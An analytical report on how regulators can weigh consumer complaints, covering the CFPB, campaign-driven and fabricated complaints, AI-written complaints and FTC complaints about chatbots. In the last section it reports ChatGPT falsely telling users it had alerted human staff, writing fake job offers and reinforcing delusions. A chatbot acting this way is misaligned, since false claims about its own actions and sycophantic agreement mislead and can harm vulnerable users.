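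The CFPB did so in August 2026. It said that narratives present one side of an issue, do not always describe a breach of the law and come from an unrepresentative group of customers. It added that it does not verify the allegations and cannot do so "as a practical matter". The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, had long made the same case, and wrote in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that "a complaint is a claim, not a finding".

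Consumer groups replied that the public was losing a way to hold companies to account. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* says that charts of the data, which the CFPB also removed, had helped people see patterns in more than 17 million complaints. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, describes repeatedly using the narratives in reporting for ProPublica because individual accounts often pointed to wider problems. Some people in finance also objected to the removal. Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, argues that the industry has lost valuable business intelligence.

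AFSA is right about what a complaint establishes, but that doesn't settle whether an agency should publish it. The FDA made the opposite choice in the same year with its real-time database of side-effect reports. The CFPB moved its old narratives to a part of its website for records released under freedom-of-information law, where people can still read them. If the narratives mislead readers, they can still do so there, though fewer people will look.

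How readers respond matters more. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh studied mortgage applications after the CFPB began publishing mortgage complaints in 2013, and found that applications fell more at banks that had drawn more complaints in the same area. People evidently used the information, which supports both sides. Publication can penalise a bad lender without any action by the agency, but it can penalise an honest one in the same way. Dou and Roh could not tell which had happened, because nobody had verified the complaints.

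### Do complaints predict confirmed violations?

Complaints can help an agency choose targets if the companies that attract more of them also break more rules. This is hard to test because an agency that investigates only the companies people complain about will find violations only there, so complaints will seem to predict violations even if they don't.

Restaurants allow a fairer test, because health inspectors visit them whether or not anyone has complained. In *Where Not to Eat?*, Kang and colleagues (2013) used Yelp reviews to predict the results of hygiene inspections in Seattle. Their model distinguished the worst offenders from clean restaurants with 82% accuracy. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho re-analysed the data in 2019 and found that this result depended on using only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, those with very good or very bad scores. Across all the inspections, reviews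 predicted scores less well than a restaurant's previous inspections did, and adding reviews to what inspectors already knew did not significantly improve the predictions.

Most restaurant reviews are about food and service, so a complaint about hygiene might be more informative than a typical review. An agency should still compare complaints with its existing records, because a complaint that only identifies a company with a long record of violations adds little.

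Complaints about stockbrokers appear to be more useful. Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, economists at the US brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, studied 181,133 brokers in 2015. They used brokers' public records to predict which of them would harm investors. These records include customer disputes, disciplinary history and past employment. The 20% of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than 55% of the harm, which they measured mainly from awards and larger settlements. Complaints were only part of the records, so the study doesn't show how well complaints alone predict harm.

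In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied complaints that had officially been rejected. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a customer's allegation from their record, for example because it is false or clearly mistaken. Brokers who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Part of the gap may exist because some brokers have few customers and so little chance of being accused, but a gap this large would be surprising if the erased allegations had all been baseless. Arbitrators often heard only the broker's side, because customers who had already settled had no reason to attend. These results are a reason not to assume that a dismissed complaint has been disproved.

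Most studies of CFPB complaints have not tested whether a high complaint rate in one year predicts a confirmed violation in the next. Ian Ayres and colleagues, for example, analysed more than 110,000 early complaints and found that some lenders drew more mortgage complaints than others relative to the number of mortgages they sold. That rate is more informative than a count, but it does not establish that those lenders broke the law. In another such study, from 2019, Kaveh Bastani and colleagues used software to sort complaint narratives into topics, which can reveal a new type of problem but does not show whether it is real.

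### Who complains, and who doesn't

The CFPB received the most complaints per person from Georgia in 2025 and the fewest from Vermont. Companies may treat customers in Georgia worse, or Georgians may be more willing to complain.

Researchers therefore look for measures of harm other than complaints. In a 2011 FTC survey, 17.3% of Black adults and 13.4% of Hispanic adults had been victims of fraud in the previous year, compared with 9.0% of non-Hispanic white adults. Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, compared complaints with the locations of known victims in consumer protection cases. Areas with large Black or Hispanic populations had fewer complaints per victim than mostly white areas.

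Differences in how often victims complain can hide real harm. If 3% of Black victims and 6% of white victims complained (invented rates), the survey's fraud rates would produce 5.2 complaints per 1,000 Black adults and 5.4 per 1,000 white adults. An agency looking only at complaints would conclude that the two groups faced about the same risk, although fraud was nearly twice as common among Black adults.

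Complaint rates also vary with language. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Constantine Kontokosta and colleagues (2017) estimated which buildings in New York City were likely to have problems with heating or hot water, then compared these estimates with tenants' complaints to the city. Neighbourhoods with fewer complaints than expected tended to have more unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English, while those with more complaints than expected tended to have higher incomes and rents. The result depends on the estimates, but differences in how much tenants care are unlikely to explain it, because all tenants without heat have a strong reason to complain.

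Taylor Begley and Amiyatosh Purnanandam found more CFPB complaints about fraud, mis-selling and poor service by banks in areas with lower incomes, less education and more minority residents. If people in those areas are also less likely to complain when something goes wrong, the complaint counts understate how much worse banks treat them.

The inequality continues after people complain. Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer (2021) found in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* that CFPB complaints from poorer postcodes were about 30% less likely to end with the customer receiving money. The type of product and the quality of the writing did not explain the gap. An agency that used payments as a sign that a complaint was justified would therefore undercount poorer people's problems twice, because fewer of them complain and because companies pay them less often when they do.

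### Have CFPB complaints led to enforcement?

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* states that, to its authors' knowledge, insights from the CFPB's complaint database have not triggered enforcement or legislation, and attributes this to the system's design. The CFPB focuses on getting each customer a reply, whereas the agencies that run the vaccine database VAERS look for patterns across reports.

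Complaints have played some part in enforcement by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In February 2017 the CFPB ordered Mastercard and UniRush, the company behind the prepaid RushCard, to pay $13 million after a technical breakdown cut customers off from their money. When it announced the order, it said it had received more than 800 complaints about the card. Before 2025 it also considered the number and severity of complaints when deciding which companies to examine, and it cited complaints to support its 2020 rules on debt collection.

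It is harder to show that complaints *triggered* a case. Agencies rarely disclose what prompted an investigation. The RushCard breakdown was national news, and the CFPB might well have acted without any complaints. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) says that obstructing complaints "undermines essential law enforcement activity". This implies that investigators rely on complaints, but the Federation gives no example of a case that began with one.

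Much of the evidence is also harder to find now. In May 2026 the CFPB deleted all its pre-2025 press releases, and it later removed 35 reports on its examinations of companies, according to American Banker's *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*. Those documents are the most likely to show whether complaints contributed to a case.

Complaints have always far outnumbered enforcement actions. The CFPB used to bring about 29 actions a year, and in 2023 it received about 1.66 million complaints. At that pace, it would bring one action for every 57,000 or so complaints.

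### The CFPB in 2025 and 2026

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) doubled in 2025 while its enforcement nearly stopped. *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports the findings of an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines agencies for Congress. The CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dismissed or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases. Its staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026. Between April 2025 and October 2026 it began one enforcement action, when about 45 would have been normal. In its *2025 enforcement lookback*, the CFPB says it now concentrates on matters such as fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and that it closed about 40% of its pending investigations to fit these priorities.

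The agency also argues that its complaint data have become unreliable. Complaints about credit reports rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025, or 88% of the total. The CFPB blames much of this on businesses that dispute accurate debts and on automated tools, so the total is a poor measure of how companies behave. But complaints about everything else also rose, from roughly 200,000 to 830,000, and that increase would be worth investigating separately.

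In February 2026 the CFPB made it harder to file a complaint. Users must now click through three extra pages of warnings, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). People with a complaint about a credit report must first dispute the error with the credit bureau and wait up to 45 days for an answer. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* says that users must also attest that their information is true. The agency later began requiring people who create an account to verify an email address and a mobile number.

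These steps may keep out some false complaints, but they could also discourage people who have little time, poor English or no stable phone number. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objected that the warnings also appear to people whose complaints have nothing to do with credit reports. Any fall in complaints after February 2026 could come from the new steps, so the CFPB would need another measure of harm to know whether customers were better off.

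Critics, too, have drawn conclusions from the rise in complaints that the data cannot support. EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026) reports a *Guardian* analysis that linked the CFPB's abandoned cases to rising complaints about the same companies. Complaints overall doubled in 2025, so a rise at those companies means little unless it was larger than the rise at similar companies that still faced cases or had never faced one.

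Outsiders cannot easily judge how the agency itself now makes such comparisons. GAO asked the CFPB how it maintains and analyses data in the changed system, but the CFPB did not answer, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). The CFPB's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

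## Can complaints be organised or invented, and can a regulator tell?

The CFPB blames much of the surge in credit-report complaints on AI tools, social media influencers and credit-repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their reports. It may be right, but a regulator can't tell whether a complaint is true from who wrote it, because a credit-repair firm can describe a real error and a customer writing alone can invent one.

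### Organised, mistaken, self-interested or invented

People who distrust a wave of complaints often run four things together.

| Kind of complaint | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True, gathered by a campaign | The harm happened, and someone else prompted the person to report it | A tenants' group asks members without heating to call the city |
| Sincere but mistaken | The person believes it, but the product did not cause the harm | A driver presses the wrong pedal and blames the car |
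| Strategic | The filer mainly wants to gain from it, whether or not it is true | An investor betting against Tesla's shares asks for a recall |
| Fabricated | Nobody had the experience described | A contractor files statements under strangers' names |

A complaint can be coordinated, self-interested and true at once. The lawyers who filed most of the side-effect reports on testosterone had a financial interest in them, but their clients may still have been harmed.

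Coordination can make complaint counts more accurate. Tenants with limited English complain less than their housing conditions would suggest, so a group that helps them complain brings the count closer to the real number of cold flats. An agency that discounted every organised complaint would discount these tenants' complaints too.

### One group and a few households

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which can fine US broadcasters for indecent material, received a few hundred indecency complaints in 2001 and about 240,000 in 2003. According to an FCC estimate quoted in ArtsJournal's *99 Percent Of FCC Complaints Made By One Group*, 99.8% of the 2003 complaints came from the Parents Television Council, a campaign group. The council also accounted for nearly all complaints in 2004, apart from some 530,000 about Janet Jackson's Super Bowl performance, according to CNN Money (2004).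 The council disputed the data.

Staff at the Parents Television Council watched prime-time television, and when they objected to a programme, they emailed almost a million members (TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results*, 2004). Members could then complain with a few clicks on a nearly complete form. The FCC logged 23,547 complaints in July 2005, and the council claimed 23,542 of them on its website (Next TV's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes*). In August the FCC logged 1,716.

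These numbers are a poor measure of indecency on television, which did not become hundreds of times worse in two years. But the complaints concerned real broadcasts that FCC staff could watch, and the commissioners sometimes agreed with the council. In March 2004 the FCC (2004) granted the council's appeal over the Golden Globes, where the singer Bono had sworn on live television. The following January, in *Complaints by Parents Television Council Against Various Broadcast Licensees* (2005), the agency denied a batch of 36 complaints from the group, finding nothing patently offensive, as TV Technology's *FCC Denies 36 TV Indecency Complaints* reported. No one could have predicted either ruling from the size of the campaign.

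In October 2004 the FCC proposed a record fine of $1.183 million against Fox stations over a reality show, citing 159 complaints. The blogger Jeff Jarvis requested copies and received 90 complaints from 23 people, nearly all with the same wording. In 2008 the FCC cut the fine to $91,000 by limiting it to stations in areas where someone had complained, so complaints still helped determine which stations were penalised.

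One household can distort a complaint count. Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received 8,760 noise complaints in 2015, and 6,852 of them, about 19 a day, came from a single residence, according to the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. DCist reported from the same study that one person made 84% of the complaints about nearby Dulles airport. In Denver, four callers made 96% of the complaints (MPR News' *Researchers* (2016)). The main complainant at Reagan National, the Italian astronaut Roberto Vittori, disputes the airport's figure, according to Plane & Pilot's *Astronaut Files Thousands Of Airport Noise Complaints*.

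Planes presumably did fly over the house. The calls are good evidence that the noise greatly bothers one household, but almost no evidence about anyone else. Counting complainants instead of complaints removes most of the distortion caused by repeat callers, as long as the agency can tell when two complaints come from the same person.

### How a common source weakens the evidence

In the earlier example, five independent complaints with a likelihood ratio of 3 each raised a 1% probability to about 71%. If all five come from one source, only the first adds evidence, and the probability rises to 2.9%.

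An agency usually doesn't know which case it is in. Suppose that each of five people has a 30% chance of complaining if the product is harmful and a 10% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that there is some chance $c$ that they aren't independent, and that all five simply follow one person's lead. (All these numbers are invented.) The combined likelihood ratio is then

$$\text{LR}=\frac{c\times 0.3+(1-c)\times 0.3^5}{c\times 0.1+(1-c)\times 0.1^5}$$

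| Chance of a common source | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the harm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 25 | 20% |
| 1% | 5.4 | 5% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.1% |
| 100% | 3 | 2.9% |

Even a 1% chance that the five complaints have a common source removes most of their value as evidence. If the product is harmless, five people will all complain independently only once in 100,000 times, so a common source, though unlikely, explains the complaints much better than coincidence does. The effect is stronger when complaints are rarer.

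An agency can therefore learn more by checking whether its first five complainants are independent than by waiting for five more. In this example, ruling out a common source would raise the probability from about 3% to 71%.

Complaints are separate evidence if the experiences behind them are independent, even if the same campaign prompted them. If two strangers complain about a chatbot after seeing a campaign group's appeal, and each has a chat log in which it advises against prescribed medication, those logs are two separate pieces of evidence. The appeal does make the number of complaints less informative, because an appeal that reaches a million people will reach some whose relatives fell ill for other reasons.

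### Invented comments

The best-documented case of mass fabrication involves public comments on a proposed rule, not complaints of harm. In 2017 the FCC asked for views on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

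About 8.5 million of the comments to the FCC came from a $4.2 million campaign funded by the broadband industry. The campaign hired marketing firms to sign up supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the findings quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The comments carried the names and details of real people who had not agreed to them (Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*). James, the New York attorney general, did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

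Most of the other fakes supported net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million of them to one California college student, who used software and made-up names.

Complaints of harm are harder to fake on this scale than comments, which only have to express an opinion, because complaints usually describe a particular event and often an account that the company can look up. But checking that each name and address belonged to a real person would not have caught the industry's 8.5 million comments. Someone had to ask the people named whether they had agreed to them. A campaign's organiser may not know that its contractors are inventing support, so even an honest denial does little to prove that the support is real. James published her findings four years after the comments arrived, long after the FCC had repealed the rules.

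### Competitors' petitions

Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act on a product, for example to require more tests before it approves a generic drug. Like a complaint, such a petition argues that a product would be unsafe or ineffective, though usually before anyone has taken it. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti studied petitions against pending generics from 2011 to 2015 in *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016). Brand-name drug companies had filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92%.

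A brand-name drug company can profit from a petition that fails, because each month without a generic may be worth far more than the legal fees. In 2017 the FTC sued the drug maker Shire ViroPharma, alleging that it had made 43 filings with the FDA to delay generic versions of one antibiotic. The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier, and did not decide whether the filings were a sham.

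If a company would file a petition whether or not the generic was unsafe, the fact that it filed is almost no evidence of danger (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). But ignoring competitors altogether would be a mistake, because the test data in a petition may still be good and competitors understand the product better than almost any customer. The FDA granted about one petition in twelve, and it may have denied some that raised a fair concern, for instance because it was already dealing with the problem.

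In 2007, Congress began requiring anyone who petitions the FDA to delay a generic drug to certify when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them. The FDA may grant the delay only if it is necessary to protect public health. An AI regulator could easily ask a developer that complains about a rival for the same two disclosures.

### Complaints written by AI

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 consumer complaints and estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in financial complaints by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with less education (19.9%, versus 17.4% elsewhere), so some of these users probably needed help with writing.

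The use of AI has grown since. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the British newspaper, quotes a Labour Party caseworker who says that people use AI in some way for half the emails the party receives. She says these emails have gone from a trickle in 2024 to an avalanche now. Researchers call the problem "agentic flooding". A council in Wales has noticed more social-services complaints that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Ireland's data protection regulator, also facing a surge in complaints, has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

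It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above the same period in 2024, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) also mentions a new renters' rights law and greater awareness of those rights. These accounts also measure workload rather than whether the complaints are true, since a chatbot can turn a real grievance into six pages as easily as an invented one.

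AI has made specific details in a complaint much weaker evidence unless the agency can check them. A chatbot given earlier complaints can quickly produce details like the knee and the key ring that made the first complaints about General Motors' ignition switch so convincing.

### The curl project

Security reports to curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, are rare in that almost every claim is checked. When a stranger reports a flaw, a small team led by Daniel Stenberg checks the code for it. The team used to pay for confirmed vulnerabilities. Before AI-written reports became common, it confirmed about 15% of reports. In 2025 the share fell to about 5%, as people sent long, confident descriptions of flaws that AI tools had made up.

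LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked only a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April almost all of them involved AI and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 about 5% had been real, so at the new pace the team would receive about six times as many real reports in the same time. In a later post, *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that invented reports have practically disappeared and that his team can barely keep up with the accurate ones.

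Ending the payments removed a motive for sending junk, but AI tools improved at about the same time, so curl's experience alone can't show which mattered more. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests better tools were a large part of it. Either way, a rule against AI-written reports would have looked reasonable in 2025, but a year later it would have discarded nearly all reports of real vulnerabilities.

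A confident report still needs checking. In May 2026 a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and Stenberg's team accepted one. The team could check them within hours because it had the code. A regulator can't check a complaint about a user's delusional episode this way, because nobody can rerun the episode.

### Should an agency wait for a second complaint?

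Economists have studied a similar problem in accusations of sexual misconduct, where there is often no hard evidence. In *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (2020), Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen assume that real victims and liars face the same costs and benefits from accusing someone. Accusations still carry some information, even though some are false, because offenders tend to repeat their offences. A real victim therefore has more reason than a liar to expect that someone else will come forward, and is more willing to speak.

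In the model, victims delay because joining an existing accusation is safer than making the first one. This is also true for liars, so observers are right to find later accusations less credible.

Product defects fit the assumption about repetition well, because a company may ship the same software to millions of people. The rest of the argument fits less well, because it requires that accusers lose something if nobody backs them up, and a person who fills in a free web form loses almost nothing. Someone who thinks their experience was unique also has no reason to expect support.

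Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici's *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) models witnesses who risk retaliation if the accused goes free, some of whom have private reasons to accuse an innocent person. A judge convicts if the defendant probably committed at least one offence, without having to say which. When the punishment is severe, the judge wants several accusations before convicting. Potential offenders respond by limiting how many people they harm, so a real victim expects to be the only one and is afraid to speak. Accusations become almost uninformative, and offences remain common. Either a lighter punishment or judging each accusation separately can make accusations more informative and deter more offences.

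The model doesn't apply directly, because a company usually can't choose how many users a defect will harm. But the company can settle quietly with the first few people who complain, which keeps other harmed users from learning that they aren't alone. If an agency acts only after, say, five complaints, the company has a reason to do this, and a dishonest campaign knows how many complaints to produce.

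Both models are theoretical, and the accusers in them calculate more carefully than most upset people do. Together they still give regulators a reason to take a light step, such as requesting logs, after a single serious complaint, and to require corroboration only for severe steps. Waiting for a second complaint can also weaken the evidence, because once the first is in the news, the agency can no longer be sure that the second is independent. As a remedy, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed an "information escrow" in 2012, which holds an accusation in confidence until someone else accuses the same person. An agency can get part of this benefit by recording exactly when each complaint arrives and giving more weight to those that came before any publicity.

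### What detection methods miss

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | True complaints it would discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical text | Form letters and copied templates | AI text that words each complaint differently | Those based on an official sample letter or written with a charity's help |
| Bursts in time | Email campaigns | Campaigns that spread out their filings | Those that follow a real breakdown affecting many people at once |
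| Shared accounts or addresses | One person posing as many | New accounts and borrowed identities | Those from families, shelters and carers |
| Proof of purchase or use | People with no connection to the product | Customers who lie or are mistaken | Those from relatives, bystanders and people who used a free service or deleted their records |
| Follow-up contact | Invented people and borrowed names | Sincere mistakes and well-prepared liars | Those from people who have moved, are ill or fear exposure |

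The three big US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, have used two of these checks. In 2020 they began to treat a complaint as the work of a credit-repair firm if, for example, it resembled at least 20 others received within 45 days or shared an email address with other consumers. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) found that around April 2020, about half of the complaints the bureaus were legally required to review got a reply saying that the bureau suspected a third party was involved and would do nothing more. The share of all complaints requiring review that ended in relief, usually a correction, fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021.

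The CFPB examined complaints that it could trace to a unique source and found that only a third of the people who filed them had received an answer about their actual problem. Some of the similarity between complaints was innocent, because the CFPB and the FTC both publish sample letters for people to copy. The law also allows consumers to use a representative, so a third party's involvement was not in itself a reason to refuse a complaint.

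In 2022 the bureaus used the filter less, and TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). If the filter had mainly been removing baseless complaints, the return of those complaints should have kept the share ending in relief below the 2019 level. The CFPB concludes that the bureaus' policies "failed and ultimately harmed consumers". The comparison is imperfect, because the bureaus also changed how they treated medical debts that year, and they may delete a disputed entry simply because checking it costs more. But such a large rise is hard to explain if most of the complaints were invented.

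The same doubt applies to the current surge in complaints. The CFPB now says that AI helps "bad actors" to flood it with spurious complaints, and it is considering a new way for companies to return complaints from people who seem to abuse the process. Yet the credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Either many of the extra complaints were justified or the bureaus gave in to many that were not, and nobody has checked a sample to find out which.

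Requiring consumers to show that they contacted the company first also causes problems. The CFPB once forwarded a credit-report complaint only if the consumer could give the tracking number of an earlier dispute, but it dropped the rule because people had lost the number or never managed to file the dispute. Company records aren't a reliable substitute. About 90% of the people in the relevant group say they have already disputed the error, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Experian's records show an earlier dispute about as often as consumers report one, but Equifax's show one for about 37% and TransUnion's for about 30%. Consumers often complain about all three bureaus at once, so most of the difference probably comes from the bureaus' records.

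The companies named in complaints also have an interest in how strict the checks are. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus and their trade groups influenced the warnings and identity requirements that the CFPB added in February 2026. The agency also plans to validate postal addresses, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026). That would stop some complaints from invented people, but it wouldn't stop someone from using a real person's name and address, as the marketing firms did in the net neutrality case.

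People working independently can produce similar content. Stenberg now receives very detailed duplicate reports because different people point similar AI tools at the same code and find the same flaw. Two users who ask a chatbot to describe the same billing error may also send nearly identical letters without having been in contact.

Follow-up contact is the most informative of the five checks and the most expensive, but an agency doesn't have to contact everyone. If it reaches a random 100 people out of 10,000 and all of them confirm that they filed the complaint, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the complaints carry borrowed or invented names. People who don't answer may be invented, or they may be real but frightened, so the agency should report them separately instead of counting them as fake.

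The other checks are more useful for sorting complaints than for rejecting them. If 500 complaints share the same wording, staff can group them, count the group as one source for now, and call a few of the people in it. If those people turn out to have their own experiences and records, the agency can count the complaints separately again, which it could not do if it had deleted them.

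## What have complaints about AI systems shown so far?

The complaints about AI companies that the FTC has released most often concern poor service and billing. Only a few allege serious psychological harm. FedScoop published a file of about 195 complaints in September 2025, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A rough sort by main subject gives these numbers:

| Main subject | Complaints |
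|---|---|
| Poor service, usage limits, missing features | 45 |
| Billing and cancellation | 40 |
| Scams by outsiders using an AI company's name | 27 |
| Privacy | 17 |
| Text withheld by the FTC | 14 |
| Psychological harm | 10 |
| Other or unclear | 42 |

The numbers are approximate, because many complaints cover more than one subject and the file cuts off long lines. In October 2025, Wired reported a similar mix in 200 complaints it had obtained that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. At least seven blamed the chatbot for delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis. Gizmodo's 93 complaints overlap with Wired's (both include the one from Utah), so the totals can't be added.

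Gizmodo printed eight of its 93 complaints in full. Six of the eight were about psychological harm, which makes complaints of that kind look more typical than they are. The 93 also included complaints that a dog fell ill after its owner followed ChatGPT's feeding advice, and that a person's skin burned after they followed its instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

Ranking companies by number of complaints would be misleading. Many complaints filed under xAI's name concern fake cryptocurrency tokens. In one case, a family wrote cheques for $50,000 and $150,000 to someone posing as Elon Musk. xAI appears to have had no part in these frauds.

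There are also fewer complainants than complaints, because some people file more than once. One person filed nearly the same text twice, accusing DeepSeek of secretly tagging users. Another complained to the FTC and wrote again eight days later to report that ChatGPT's "violations" had risen to 145.

Five complaints about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 share a template, with the same headings and almost the same list of laws. The complainants, who live in Singapore, Taiwan, mainland China and elsewhere outside the US, filled in their own losses, such as 24, 90 or 250 hours of extra work. One of the five came from the person whose psychiatric treatment had suffered, so an agency that deleted them all as copies would lose a medical detail that a psychiatrist could confirm.

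### Which complaints could an agency check?

The longest complaints are often the hardest to use. One person offered nearly 5,000 screenshots and a log of 405 harmful incidents as proof that OpenAI had run a secret psychological experiment on them. Six short complaints, among the least dramatic in the file, may be the most useful. In each, a customer says they bought an annual Claude subscription without meaning to. One blamed a mistranslated button on the Japanese page, and another blamed small print. An investigator could look at the subscription page as it was then and ask Anthropic how many annual customers had requested a refund within a few days.

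Several people offered a chatbot's own words as proof. One said ChatGPT had admitted using their data after they had opted out. Another said three versions of ChatGPT had confirmed that OpenAI stole their ideas, and a third claimed $173,000 in penalties that ChatGPT had supposedly acknowledged. A customer believed Anthropic was charging for a new model while supplying an old one, and had asked the model which one it was.

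A chatbot's admission that the company behind it did something wrong is very weak evidence, because the chatbot could produce the same admission whether or not it was true. It generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, usually without access to the company's internal records, and it often agrees with a user who presses it.

A transcript is much better evidence of what the chatbot told the user. According to one complaint, ChatGPT convinced a man between May and August 2025 that technology companies wanted to hire him, and wrote him two fake job offers with salaries of $96,500 and $122,000. If OpenAI's logs match his 50 screenshots, they would establish that this happened and that ChatGPT was involved. Confirmation from the companies would show that the jobs did not exist.

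One user's transcript can corroborate an unusual detail in another user's complaint. A person in Pennsylvania complained that in April 2025 ChatGPT falsely claimed to have alerted human staff and to be contacting them every hour. The next month ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery, that it was escalating their conversation within OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed Brooks's full transcript, and OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT could not file such reports. The transcript makes the Pennsylvania person's account of ChatGPT's behaviour more credible, but it doesn't show that waiting for help raised their blood pressure, as they also alleged.

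### What makes AI complaints hard to prove

Users can save a conversation, but they can also edit it or select the worst part. A screenshot may leave out an earlier request to write fiction, or saved instructions that changed how the chatbot behaved. The company's log, if it still exists, can show what was left out or changed. OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days, so an agency that wants the log has to ask quickly.

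Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, because they generate text partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations with people in crisis (an invented rate). An investigator who tested 100 such conversations would have a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. But if a million people in crisis each had one conversation a week, about 100 of them would get dangerous advice each week. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the investigator would need to test about 30,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice in any of them.

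Short tests may miss problems that appear in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as conversations get longer. A complaint from Washington state describes 71 exchanges over 57 minutes, in which ChatGPT repeatedly assured the user that they were not hallucinating and then took it back. To check this complaint, investigators would need to recreate a conversation of about that length with the same version of the model. Companies change their models often, sometimes without notice, so a test of today's ChatGPT may reveal little about the version someone used last year.

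The hardest problem is that the alleged harm may have affected the person's judgement. The Washington complaint ends by calling itself testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped write it. A person in Virginia wrote that ChatGPT had made them believe they were a target for assassination, and that fear had kept them awake for more than 24 hours. But a psychiatrist quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said that sleep loss, drugs, trauma and fever can all trigger psychosis. The sleeplessness could have been a result of the delusion, a cause of it, or both.

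Such complaints can still be useful, because someone who is badly mistaken about what is happening to them may have saved an accurate copy of what the chatbot wrote. Anyone reviewing the logs can then answer the questions that the person can't, except what would have happened without the chatbot.

Companies rely on that exception. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to PolitiFact, the company replied that he had shown risk factors long before he started using ChatGPT. Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out harm from ChatGPT, because a product can do the most harm to people who were already at risk.

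### Why the numbers don't give a rate of harm

OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The table counts people who showed signs of illness, whatever the cause, so comparing its first row with Wired's seven complaints in two and a half years doesn't show that only a tiny fraction of the harm was reported. OpenAI could have published the same estimate, and the FTC could have received the same seven complaints, whether ChatGPT had made none of the 560,000 people worse or 50,000 of them.

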